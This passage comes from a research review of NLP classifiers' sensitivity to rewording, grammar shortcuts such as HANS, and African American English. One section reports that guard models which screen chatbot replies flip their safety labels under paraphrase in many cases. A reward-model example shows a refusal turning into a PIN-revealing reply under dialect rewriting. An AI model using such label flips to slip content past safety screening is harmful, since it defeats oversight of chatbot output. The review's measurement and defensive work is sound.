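Kostić and colleagues conclude that language models depend more on familiar words than on sentence structure. On MMLU, changing the words had a much larger effect than changing the structure, but this is weak evidence because the synonyms damaged some of the questions. Llama was instructed to keep technical terms, yet in the paper's example about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, it changed the correct answer from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which might make even a student who knew the theory hesitate. On SQuAD, where the synonym program could not change the answer, vocabulary mattered only slightly more than structure.

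Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models lost more points on MMLU. The correlation between size and loss was 0.84 for vocabulary changes and 0.72 for structural changes. On SQuAD, larger models lost less. Kostić and colleagues conclude that larger models can be more fragile, but the MMLU correlation probably arises because weak models have little accuracy to lose. The smallest Llama scored 25.7% on the original questions, and guessing gives 25%, so rewording could hardly lower its score. The next table therefore also shows each loss as a share of the model's accuracy above 25%.

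| Model | MMLU accuracy (%) | Loss, structure (points) | Share of accuracy above guessing | Loss, vocabulary (points) | Share of accuracy above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0 | 2.0 | 6% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 2.3 | 6% | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 1.6 | 3% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 1.3 | 4% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | 2.4 | 5% | 8.7 | 19% |
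| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5 | 1.6 | 3% | 9.5 | 18% |

By this measure, larger models are no more fragile than smaller ones, and the largest Llama and Gemma lost the smallest share when the structure changed. The shares lost when the vocabulary changed were similar across models, between 15% and 24% for all but the two that scored near or below the level of guessing. This is roughly what one would expect if the synonyms had made about a sixth of the questions unanswerable for any model.

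Rearranging a sentence may affect a model's output because models associate sentence structure with particular topics. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, 2025) found that models can learn links between a subject area and its common part-of-speech sequences, and that these links sometimes override a prompt's meaning. A model could then answer a question incorrectly because its structure is unusual for the subject, even if every word is familiar.

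### Training guard models to be consistent

Guard models are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe, and developers use them to screen chatbots' replies. Pinneri and Louizos (November 2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six of them, two sizes each of LLaMA Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. A small language model reworded each reply in several ways, then discarded any rewording it classified as having a different meaning. A reply counted as flipped if at least one rewording received a different label from the original.

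The published average flip rates of 28% to 51% are misleading as estimates for everyday use because Pinneri and Louizos sorted replies into three groups by the guard model's original score and gave each group equal weight, whatever its size. Flip rates were 36% to 75% for replies the model had classified as unsafe with high confidence, 24% to 83% for those it had classified with low confidence, and below 1% for those it had classified as safe with high confidence. If most replies fall in the last group, the overall flip rate is far below 28%.

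Their remedy is consistency training without any labels.

1. Run the guard model on all $n$ versions of a reply, which gives each version $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being safe.
2. Choose one target probability $\hat{p}$ for the whole set.
3. Adjust a small set of added weights to bring every version's probability closer to the target, by lowering the loss

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert p_i - \hat{p} \rvert$$

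The choice of target matters because the model has no correct label to learn from. Suppose five versions have probabilities of being safe of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. Using their mean, 0.58, would teach the model to call all five safe. Pinneri and Louizos instead convert the scores to log-odds and check whether they are skewed. When a few versions look much safer than the rest, as here, they use the 25th percentile, 0.35, and the model learns to call all five unsafe. When a few look much less safe, they use the 75th percentile, and when the scores are balanced, they use the 40th.

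With this target, the average flip rate across the six models fell from 36% to 15%. Average accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate benchmark with human labels, rose by 1.6 points. (The paper's figure of about 2.5% is a relative gain.) Training towards the mean often produced even fewer flips, but it lowered accuracy because the models became more likely to label any text safe. Consistency also has limited value when the labels are poor. After training, both ShieldGemma models were right on only 49% of BeaverTails, where there are two possible labels.

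Some of the flips may have been correct, because the filter for meaning was imperfect. When Pinneri and Louizos tested it on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. It probably did better on the rewordings, because only about a quarter of the test pairs were close in meaning, and the share was likely higher among the rewordings. But training on any rewording that really changed a reply from safe to unsafe would have made the guard model less likely to change its label when it should. The gains were also less reliable on writing styles absent from training, where flips among replies confidently rated safe became more common for three of the six models.

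### Rewording the instructions

With a prompted model, the instructions can vary as well as the text. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026), Subasic, Levert and colleagues studied language models that grade other models' writing, for example by answering yes or no or giving a score from 1 to 5. They kept the judged text fixed and compared the original instructions with four rewordings. The paper calls the changes syntactic, but the rewordings also differ a good deal in vocabulary. For example, one version uses "understandable" where another uses "clear and easy to comprehend".

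Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all judgments match and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance. Five runs with the same instructions had a kappa of 0.89. For different wordings, they report 0.24, although their detailed results for five models average 0.40. People who followed the same reworded instructions reached 0.80, so even at 0.40 the models were much less consistent than people.

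Kappa can make the practical effect look larger than it is. It counts a change from 7 to 8 on a ten-point scale as a complete disagreement, and open-ended grading on such a scale had one of the lowest values, 0.28. The more concrete task of judging whether an answer was faithful to its evidence had a kappa of 0.69. Kappa can also be low when nearly all answers are the same, and on yes-or-no questions the original instructions produced the majority answer 94.7% of the time.

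*Global Automation Atlas* (May 2026) used a simpler measure on a similar labelling task, the share of labels that stayed the same when the instructions were reworded. A language model labelled 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not, and three rewordings of its instructions left 84% to 89% of the labels unchanged.

Subasic and colleagues had a judge rank four models under differently worded instructions, and the rewording sometimes changed which model came first. When the judge graded factual answers for correctness, 43% of rank positions differed between wordings, but on one set of open-ended conversations the ranking never changed. These rankings used only 100 examples per task, so models of similar quality could easily swap places.

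Averaging the scores from all five wordings improved agreement with human scores on three datasets, raising the correlations from 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49 with the original instructions alone to 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54. Subasic and colleagues recommend using only scores that more than half of the wordings agree on, which gave 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55. But this leaves out the texts on which the wordings disagree, which are probably the hardest to judge. When they filled in the missing scores with averages, the correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, better than plain averaging on only one of the three datasets.

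## Do classifiers notice when grammar changes the meaning?

Encoders fine-tuned on ordinary NLI data mostly fail to detect when grammar changes the meaning. In 2019, BERT labeled almost every inference like "The lawyer saw the actor, so the actor saw the lawyer" as valid. A few hundred extra training examples fix that particular mistake. GPT-4 did not make it in a 2024 test, but it still made related ones.

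A classifier that ignores word order can score very well on label-preserving paraphrases, so detecting the problem requires sentences that use the same words but differ in meaning.

### Three shortcuts that usually work

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test of this kind, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which targets three shortcuts that a model could use in place of grammar. For each shortcut, the table shows how many MNLI training pairs support it and how many contradict it. It also shows BERT's percentage accuracy on HANS when the shortcut gives the right answer and when it gives the wrong one.

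| Shortcut | Assumes the premise entails | Example where it fails | MNLI pairs for / against | BERT, shortcut right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | anything built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 | 95 / 16 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken stretch of it | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 | 99 / 4 |
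| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 | 98 / 16 |

HANS has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 pairs each, and the shortcut gives the right answer in half of them. The two labels are entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing scores 50%. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that still make sense when the subject and object are swapped, because a model could reject "The book read the student" as implausible without using grammar.

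Models learn the shortcuts because most of the relevant training examples support them. For each MNLI pair that contradicts the lexical overlap shortcut, about eight support it, so a model that adopts the shortcut has little loss left to reduce. Even the 261 exceptions give a model little reason to learn grammar. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model can handle those with a second shortcut about the word "not".

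None of this was visible in BERT's 84% accuracy on MNLI. People also find HANS harder than MNLI. The 95 crowd workers who passed simple checks averaged 76%, and three annotators with training in linguistics averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so the shortcuts don't explain their mistakes.

### What HANS-like examples taught BERT

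McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the same 30 templates to the MNLI training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT trained on the enlarged set scored 100% on every part of HANS and 84.4% on MNLI, compared with 84.1% before.

BERT could have reached that accuracy by memorising the templates, so the researchers repeated the training, leaving out six templates each time. Some of the learning carried over to the omitted templates. On pairs like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" and "The lawyer saw the banker", accuracy rose from 22% to 98% even though BERT had not trained on any pairs of that kind.

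When the researchers left passives that entail their hypothesis out of the training set, BERT's accuracy on such passives fell from 100% to 0%. The training set still contained passives that don't entail their hypothesis, and BERT had apparently replaced one shortcut with another by learning that a passive premise means no entailment.

### Swapping subjects and objects

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, considered two explanations for BERT's failures. Under the representational inadequacy hypothesis, BERT never learned the relevant syntax, so it should need many examples of each construction. Under the missed connection hypothesis, BERT learned the syntax, but fine-tuning on MNLI did not teach it to apply that knowledge, so a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on others as well.

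Their most effective method took a hypothesis from MNLI, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", and used it as a new premise. They then swapped its subject and object to make the new hypothesis, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They labeled every such pair as non-entailment, but some of these labels were wrong. For example, "The buyer met the seller" does entail "The seller met the buyer".

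Min and colleagues added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI. With 1,215, about 0.3% of the training set, accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs where the shortcut fails rose from 28% to 73%, and MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. Most of the gain was there with 405 pairs (71%), but 101 gave only 46%. (The 28% averages 100 training runs, which may be why it is higher than the 16% in the earlier table.)

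The next table shows accuracy in percent before and after training on 1,215 swaps, including the pairs where entailment is the right answer.

| HANS pairs | Right answer: not entailed | Right answer: entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19 → 100 | |
| Prepositional phrases | 41 → 89 | 100 → 86 |
| Relative clauses | 33 → 83 | 99 → 89 |
| Conjunctions | 45 → 81 | 83 → 66 |
| Passives | 1 → 13 | 100 → 67 |
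| All lexical overlap | 28 → 73 | 96 → 77 |
| All subsequence | 5 → 23 | 99 → 85 |
| All constituent | 13 → 18 | 99 → 97 |

The 45-point gain therefore overstates the improvement. BERT also answered "entailment" less often when that was correct, so its average accuracy over both kinds of overlap pair rose by only 13 points, from 62% to 75%. On passives, the average fell from about 50% to 40%.

Training on passives barely helped with HANS passives either. Random shuffling, in which Min and colleagues scrambled the words of both sentences and assigned a random label, didn't teach BERT that word order matters. Accuracy was 19% to 35%, depending on the number of added examples, compared with 28% with no added data.

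### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

Min and colleagues conclude that both explanations hold, for different constructions. The classifier improved on relative clauses even though the added pairs contained none, which suggests that it had already learned about them but wasn't using what it had learned. Its failure on passives suggests that it hadn't learned enough about them.

A shallower explanation fits much of the table. In every added pair, the hypothesis reordered the premise's words and did not follow from it, so BERT could have learned only that a changed order means "no". In the paper's examples, the order changes in all four constructions with large gains. It stays the same between "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", where accuracy reached only 13%, and in the subsequence and constituent pairs, where the gains were also small.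 The rule also gives the wrong answer when a reordered hypothesis is entailed, as "The tourists supported the authors" is by "The authors were supported by the tourists", and accuracy there fell by a third.

Word order can't be the whole explanation, though. BERT accepted 76% of pairs like "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" and "The judges saw the athlete", in which the second sentence follows from the first even though the word order changes. So BERT seems to use some grammar for relative clauses, but mostly word order for passives.

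Studies of language models' internals also suggest that the models contain knowledge that has little influence. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared the vectors that BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon produce for sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", its passive version, and a version with the roles reversed. Unlike people's similarity ratings, the similarity of the vectors depended on sentence structure rather than on who saved whom. Yet some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, did track who did what. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), amplifying several syntax-processing heads by 50% raised Gemma 3 1B's HANS score only slightly, from 52.3%, which is close to guessing, to 54.9%.

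### How newer models do

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight prompted models on HANS. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on cases where each shortcut gives the wrong answer, and their average accuracy over all six parts of HANS. "With examples" means that the prompt included three labelled pairs from MNLI.

| Model and prompt | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All six parts |
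|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, instructions only | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 100.0 | 61.3 | 94.0 | 90.6 |
| GPT-3.5, instructions only | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 | 63.0 |
| GPT-3.5, with examples | 38.7 | 23.3 | 9.3 | 58.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, instructions only | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 | 56.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, with examples | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 51.3 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts when they answer without reasoning first, but the evidence is weak. With examples in the prompt, the largest Llama 2 gave the shortcut answer far more often than the smallest, but all three sizes averaged between 51% and 58% on HANS. They were close to guessing and differed mainly in which answer they gave by default. GPT-4, the best model in the test, was also the least affected by shortcuts.

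Small encoders have not improved without changes to their training. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training scored 52.4% on HANS. A debiasing method that finds shortcuts and trains the model to rely on them less raised this to 63.8% but lowered the MNLI score by 0.9 points. On the overlap pairs where the shortcut fails, accuracy rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, but with a standard deviation of 19 points over three runs.

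The closest evidence for models from 2026 comes from tests that damage the text rather than reverse its meaning. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed or shuffled words in NLI pairs and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. When the words were shuffled, four open-weight models kept 32% to 52% of that accuracy on MNLI and at most 27% on ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool a model.

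The difference comes from how people wrote the datasets. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis gets 54% on MNLI, because words such as "not" and "never" often signal a contradiction. To rule out memorisation of MNLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote 368 new pairs, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. With the nouns removed, all eight LLMs kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. They scored 93% to 98% on the intact pairs without cues, so they don't need the cues. We can't tell from MNLI accuracy whether a model is using grammar. We can't fully tell from the new pairs either, because they don't specifically test who did what to whom.

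### Answering from the sentence pattern

A model can also make the opposite error and rely on grammar too much. Shaib and colleagues studied this in 2025, in experiments on links between sentence patterns and subject areas. A pattern is a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. In one of their examples, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

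They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 statements linking pairs of names, such as Paris and France. The statements covered places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of relation, such as country or genre, had its own sentence pattern, but every pattern meant only that the two things were associated. They then asked the models to complete the pairs in prompts that used either the usual pattern or one from another subject area. The table shows the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy in percent.

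| Wording | Usual pattern | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 93 | 56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | 84 | 50 |

The drop from 94% to 40% shows that the answer depended on the familiar phrasing, because a model that had only memorised that Paris goes with France would do equally well in both columns. The antonym row shows that reversing the meaning made no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same. The smaller models lost 41 and 51 points on the training wording.

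The random words follow the same part-of-speech pattern, but accuracy on them was only 13%, which weakens the claim that the pattern itself triggers the answer. The model evidently needed a recognisable sentence as well. The training data were also extreme, with one pattern for each relation, so the experiment shows that models can learn such links but not how often ordinary training produces them.

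Shaib and colleagues also looked for evidence from ordinary training by testing existing models on tasks that included classifying the sentiment of tweets. After synonym changes, GPT-4o scored 69% with prompt patterns from the task's "own" area and 36% with others, and OLMo-2-7B scored 85% and 48%. These gaps are much weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment, because the patterns were sorted by the model's own results. A pattern counted as familiar to the area if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as foreign if it didn't. Prompts that a model has already failed will tend to fail again after a synonym change, whatever the cause, so some gap would appear even in a model that didn't link patterns to areas. The samples also look tiny, since GPT-4o-mini's scores on this task are all multiples of an eighth or a ninth.

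### Can training for invariance make a model less sensitive?

Training a classifier to give similar texts the same label can make it more likely to miss changes in meaning, because texts that count as similar may not mean the same thing. Measured by shared words, "The lawyer saw the actor" is closer to "The actor saw the lawyer" than to its own passive, "The actor was seen by the lawyer." Training that uses this measure will therefore cover the reversed sentence, which has a different meaning, before the passive, which has the same meaning. Chen and colleagues blame this mismatch for the result described at the start, where training on random synonyms made BERT more likely to miss antonyms.

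The damage depends on the method. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of synonym attacks and of antonym attacks (which change the correct label) against BERT.

| Training | MNLI, synonyms | MNLI, antonyms | Quora pairs, synonyms | Quora pairs, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 | 21.2 | 44.9 |
| Random synonyms | 10.6 | 63.3 | 4.8 | 50.1 |
| A2T | 21.7 | 56.5 | 14.7 | 36.3 |
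| Balanced | 25.7 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 16.2 |

Training with A2T, which searches under strict limits for synonyms that hurt the model's predictions, did not make BERT worse on antonyms, but it made RoBERTa worse by 1 to 2 points. Adversarial training therefore doesn't always make models worse on antonyms, though pushing hard for invariance to synonyms risks it.

The last row is Chen and colleagues' own remedy, which trains on both kinds of change. For each text $x$, it makes a synonym version $x_s$ and an antonym version $x_a$, and adds a penalty based on the distances $d$ between the model's vectors for them:

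$$L = \max\big(0,\; d(x, x_s) + m - d(x, x_a)\big)$$

The penalty is zero when the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least the margin $m$. With this training, BERT's accuracy on unaltered MNLI examples was 84.7%, compared with 84.0% with ordinary training. The method protects less well against synonym attacks than training on synonyms alone. It may also succeed with antonyms partly because the training and the attack draw on the same dictionary.

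These experiments change words, but a similar approach seems to work for grammar. Min and colleagues also tried a mixture of swaps and passives, where some of the passives kept the original meaning and were labeled as entailment. With 405 examples, BERT got 64% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right and still got 92% of the entailed ones, an average of 78%. Swaps alone averaged 74% with the same number of examples. They beat the mixture only on the non-entailed pairs, although the researchers rate them as more effective.

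Training on paraphrases can also help a model on unfamiliar data. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, trained small "student" models to imitate larger "teachers" on paraphrases, after rejecting any that would change the label. They weighted each training text by $e^{-D/\tau}$, where $D$ is how much the teacher's predictions differ across the paraphrases and $\tau$ controls how much that disagreement lowers the weight. Average accuracy on NLI data unlike the training set was 4.34 points higher than with standard imitation. The weighting assumes that a teacher with consistent predictions is relying on meaning, but a teacher whose predictions didn't depend on word order would also be consistent when a paraphrase only rearranged the words, and its mistakes would get full weight.

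## Do classifiers work less well on dialects, and does dialect training help?

Rewriting sentiment and NLI test sentences in African American English (AAE) lowers the accuracy of encoder models by about 1 to 4 points. Training on both AAE and Standard American English usually recovers around half of that loss or more. Toxicity classifiers have a separate problem. The people who label their training data often mark harmless AAE as offensive, and the classifiers learn to do the same.

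### Turning GLUE into AAE

Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *VALUE*, wrote a program that rewrites most of the GLUE tasks in AAE and keeps the original labels. Its rules cover 11 grammatical features from linguists' descriptions of the dialect. For example, it drops forms of "be" ("We better than before"), leaves verbs uninflected ("She study linguistics") and marks the immediate future with "finna" ("I'm finna leave"). Many of the rules apply only in certain grammatical contexts, so a parser first labels each word's part of speech and role in the sentence. "He doesn't have a camera" can become "He don't have no camera", but the rule for double negatives requires an indefinite noun, so it would not add "no" before "the camera".

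The program also swaps vocabulary. To find word pairs, the researchers trained word vectors on tweets, averaged the vector differences between known pairs of standard and AAE words, and looked for other pairs that differ in the same direction. After they removed bad matches by hand, 1,988 pairs remained, such as "sister" and "sista".

Three AAE speakers judged each of 2,556 sentences that the grammar rules had rewritten. Depending on the rule, a majority accepted 91% to 98% of the changes, and all three accepted 58% to 85%. In early rounds, the speakers disagreed more about what sounds acceptable in a given social setting than about grammar, so they helped design a version of the task that asked about the two separately. The researchers left out the use of "ass" as part of a pronoun, as in "I divorced his ass", because the speakers found it sensitive. Outsiders have long mistaken this use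 for swearing.

Speakers also helped build a second, more reliable test set. They either confirmed that a rewritten sentence was natural or wrote their own version. For SST-2, this gave 592 sentences, 404 straight from the program and 188 from the speakers.

### How much accuracy falls, and how much training recovers

The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy (%) on SST-2, MNLI and QNLI (matching questions with answers) after training on standard English alone or on both standard English and rule-generated AAE.

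| Task and training | Standard English | AAE grammar only | AAE grammar and words | Speaker-checked AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, standard | 94.6 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 92.0 |
| SST-2, both | 94.8 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 93.2 |
| MNLI, standard | 83.6 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| MNLI, both | 83.8 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| QNLI, standard | 92.8 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| QNLI, both | 92.8 | 92.5 | 92.3 | 92.0 |

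On SST-2, training on both varieties closed 68% of the gap for rule-made AAE and 46% for the speaker-checked set. It closed 100% and 80% on MNLI, and 64% and 50% on QNLI. Accuracy on standard English did not fall on any of the three tasks, so dialect training offers a better trade-off than the robust encodings for typos.

The figures for speaker-checked AAE are rough. The 592 reviews in that set are a different sample from the ordinary test set, and Ziems and colleagues do not give RoBERTa's accuracy on their standard English versions, so some of the apparent loss could come from harder reviews. A score of 92% on 592 reviews also has a sampling error of about 1.1 points, and the 1.2-point gain from training is about seven reviews. The difference between 68% and 46% is too uncertain to show that training works less well on natural AAE.

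Another reason both figures may be too high is that the same program made the training sentences and most of the test sentences. Iyyer and colleagues' paraphrase experiments had the same weakness.

Grammar accounts for much of the loss. On SST-2, the grammar rules alone lowered RoBERTa's score by 1.4 points, and adding the word swaps increased the drop to 2.2 points. Teaching the model only new vocabulary would probably leave much of the loss in place.

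### Which features cause the errors?

To compare dialect features, Ziems and colleagues applied one feature at a time to the hypotheses of MNLI pairs that RoBERTa had classified correctly. The table shows how often this caused the model to misclassify the pair. The last column is that rate multiplied by the number of pairs.

| Feature | New errors | Pairs tested | Number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
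| Negative inversion ("don't no suffering last forever") | 9.1% | 11 | 1 |
| Double negatives | 6.9% | 625 | 43 |
| Word swaps | 5.9% | 4,902 | 290 |
| Relative clauses without "who" or "that" | 5.9% | 324 | 19 |
| Dropped "be" and other auxiliaries | 4.2% | 1,477 | 62 |
| "Been" and "done" as tense markers | 3.1% | 457 | 14 |
| Uninflected verbs | 2.9% | 1,526 | 44 |

Negative inversion has the highest error rate, but it is based on a single error. Word swaps caused the most errors in total because they apply to far more sentences. Of the grammatical features with enough cases to judge, double negatives did the most harm.

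RoBERTa switched its answer to "contradiction" in about two-thirds of the errors with double negatives. A likely cause is that negative words are associated with contradictions in MNLI. A model that relies on this association would treat the extra negative word in "He don't have no camera" as further evidence of a contradiction.

These rates are higher than the overall 0.8-point loss on MNLI because they exclude answers that changed from wrong to right.

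### Other Englishes

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to 189 features and 50 varieties of English. Its rules come from an atlas in which linguists recorded how common each feature is in each variety. The program always applies obligatory features and applies rare ones 30% of the time, so its sentences have fewer dialect features than VALUE's, which have as many as possible.

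Speakers of ten varieties checked 92 of the rules and accepted at least 81% of the changes each rule made. But mistakes add up when many rules apply to one sentence. Only 66% of the changed questions in Indian English were free of errors, compared with 83% in Chicano English, a variety much closer to standard American English.

The experiments cover question answering, translation and turning questions into database queries, so they bear on classification only indirectly. On questions about a passage, RoBERTa scored 81.8 in standard English, 81.5 in Chicano English, 76.6 in AAE, 76.1 in Indian English and 68.8 in Singapore English. Training on rule-generated text in the same variety closed 87% of the gap for AAE, 74% for Indian English and 88% for Singapore English. A model trained on a mixture of all the dialect features also did much better on these three varieties, but lost 1.2 points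 on standard English.

### One adapter for every task, or one for every feature

The training in VALUE needs a new AAE copy of the training set for every task. In *TADA*, Held, Ziems and Yang (2023) tried to teach a model AAE once and reuse the result. They inserted an adapter, a small set of extra weights, between the model's existing layers and trained only those weights.

1. Take 1,000 standard English sentences and rewrite them in AAE with the rules.
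2. Run each standard sentence through the original model and its AAE version through the model with the adapter. This gives two vectors for the whole text, $C_{\text{std}}$ and $C_{\text{AAE}}$.
3. Train the adapter to bring the two vectors together by lowering the distance $\lVert C_{\text{std}} - C_{\text{AAE}} \rVert_2$.
4. Combine the adapter with others that have learned tasks such as sentiment classification from standard English only.

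The researchers also trained a second network to tell the two versions apart, and trained the adapter to make them harder for that network to distinguish. Leaving this step out lowered the average score by only 0.3 points.

Liu, Held and Yang (2023), in *DADA*, trained a separate adapter for each of nearly 200 dialect features. A further layer then decides how much each adapter contributes to a given text. If $h$ is the output of one of the model's layers and $a_i$ is the output of adapter $i$, the combined output is

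$$o = \sum_i s_i\, a_i^\top V, \qquad s_i = \frac{e^{(h^\top Q)\cdot(a_i^\top K)}}{\sum_j e^{(h^\top Q)\cdot(a_j^\top K)}}$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are weights that the layer learns. This suits the way people use dialects, because one speaker may drop "be" often and another rarely. It also means that software does not have to identify the dialect before it classifies the text.

On MNLI in five dialects, DADA raised RoBERTa's average accuracy from 83.0% to 85.6%, closing about 73% of the gap to its original 86.6% on standard English. Ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of dialects is much simpler and reached 85.3%, only 0.3 points lower. Training a separate adapter for each dialect reached 85.9%, but a developer would need to know which adapter to use.

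The next table shows scores on versions of GLUE converted to AAE by rules. The two halves use different base models and slightly different sets of tasks, so methods can be compared only within each half. The last column leaves out CoLA, the grammaticality task.

| Model and training | CoLA | SST-2 | Average | Average without CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, standard English | 14.1 | 92.1 | 74.7 | 84.8 |
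| RoBERTa, TADA | 29.5 | 91.9 | 77.5 | 85.6 |
| RoBERTa, AAE adapter for each task | 40.2 | 93.6 | 80.8 | 87.5 |
| FLAN-T5, standard English | 21.1 | 92.1 | 77.6 | 87.0 |
| FLAN-T5, plain AAE adapter | 18.2 | 92.9 | 77.5 | 87.4 |
| FLAN-T5, DADA | 26.3 | 93.7 | 79.4 | 88.2 |

Liu and colleagues were surprised that the plain AAE adapter lowered FLAN-T5's average slightly below the baseline, from 77.59 to 77.47. The drop came from CoLA. Without it, the adapter scored 0.4 points above the baseline, so dialect training did help on the rest of the benchmark, though less than DADA did.

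CoLA also accounts for about three-quarters of TADA's gain. On the other tasks TADA added an average of 0.8 points, and on SST-2 it made no real difference. Training a new adapter on AAE works clearly better, but has to be repeated for each task.

CoLA probably does not belong in this average. Its labels record whether a sentence is acceptable in standard English, so a classifier that marks "She study linguistics" as unacceptable is doing what it was trained to do. The sentence is grammatical in AAE, but judging it by AAE grammar is a different task. VALUE has no speaker-checked version of CoLA because it was unclear how to translate an ungrammatical standard English sentence into ungrammatical AAE.

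Liu and colleagues also tested the May 2023 version of ChatGPT on 500 examples per task. Telling it that it was a native speaker of the dialect lowered its average from 68.4 to 59.0, much as Claude 3 Sonnet did worse when told that a writer was not a native speaker. They conclude that larger models do not solve the dialect problem, but they give no ChatGPT scores for standard English. Its average may be low only because, unlike FLAN-T5, it was not fine-tuned on these tasks. On SST-2 it scored 95.0, higher than any model in the table.

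### Is rule-made AAE a good substitute for the real thing?

In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English (AAE) to rewrite 1,216 standard English prompts in their own words. The prompts are programming, planning, math and logic problems. The logic problems are the closest to classification because many have a fixed set of possible answers.

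The models' average success rate, all from 2024 or earlier, fell from 59.7% to 52.9% overall and from 76.8% to 70.6% on logic. GPT-o1, the most accurate, lost 2.6 points overall. Asking the models to rephrase each prompt in standard English before answering recovered only part of the loss.

When Lin and colleagues rewrote the same prompts using rules like VALUE's, success rates generally fell further as more AAE features were added. But even the prompts with the most features lowered success rates less than the versions AAE speakers wrote themselves. One reason is that the rules don't capture changes to whole phrases, such as when a speaker replaced "encode the answer" with "wrap it up".

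If the same holds for classifiers, VALUE underestimates their losses. It probably also overstates the benefit of training, because training on its rules doesn't expose a model to phrases like "wrap it up". However, that phrase is also vaguer than the original, so lost detail may explain part of the drop, although the researchers did check that the rewritten prompts kept the essential information.

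In Multi-VALUE, by contrast, the rules slightly exaggerated the loss. RoBERTa scored 76.1 on Indian English questions generated by rules and 77.7 after speakers corrected them. This is a weaker test of natural language, because correcting a generated sentence leaves most of its wording in place.

A study of reward models, which score chatbot replies, also suggests that rules can exaggerate. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better than the other. When they converted the prompts and replies with VALUE's grammar rules and another set of rules for spelling, the models picked the better reply 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored a reply that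 gave a PIN higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 models also gave higher scores to standard English replies than to rule-made AAE versions of them. This pattern did not hold for AAE that people had written, mostly tweets. Six models scored the standard English translations significantly higher, nine scored the AAE originals higher, and two showed no clear difference. The models may therefore have given the rule-made text lower scores because it sounded unnatural rather than because it was AAE. In an earlier check of the spelling rules, AAE speakers had rated the results only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. But Mire and colleagues scored the human-written texts without a prompt, which is not how reward models normally work, so the two results are not directly comparable.

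African American English (AAE) generated by rules can be easier or harder for a model than real AAE. It is useful for finding which dialect features cause errors, but a 2-point loss on a rule-generated test does not mean that real users would see the same loss.

### Dialect training in 2026

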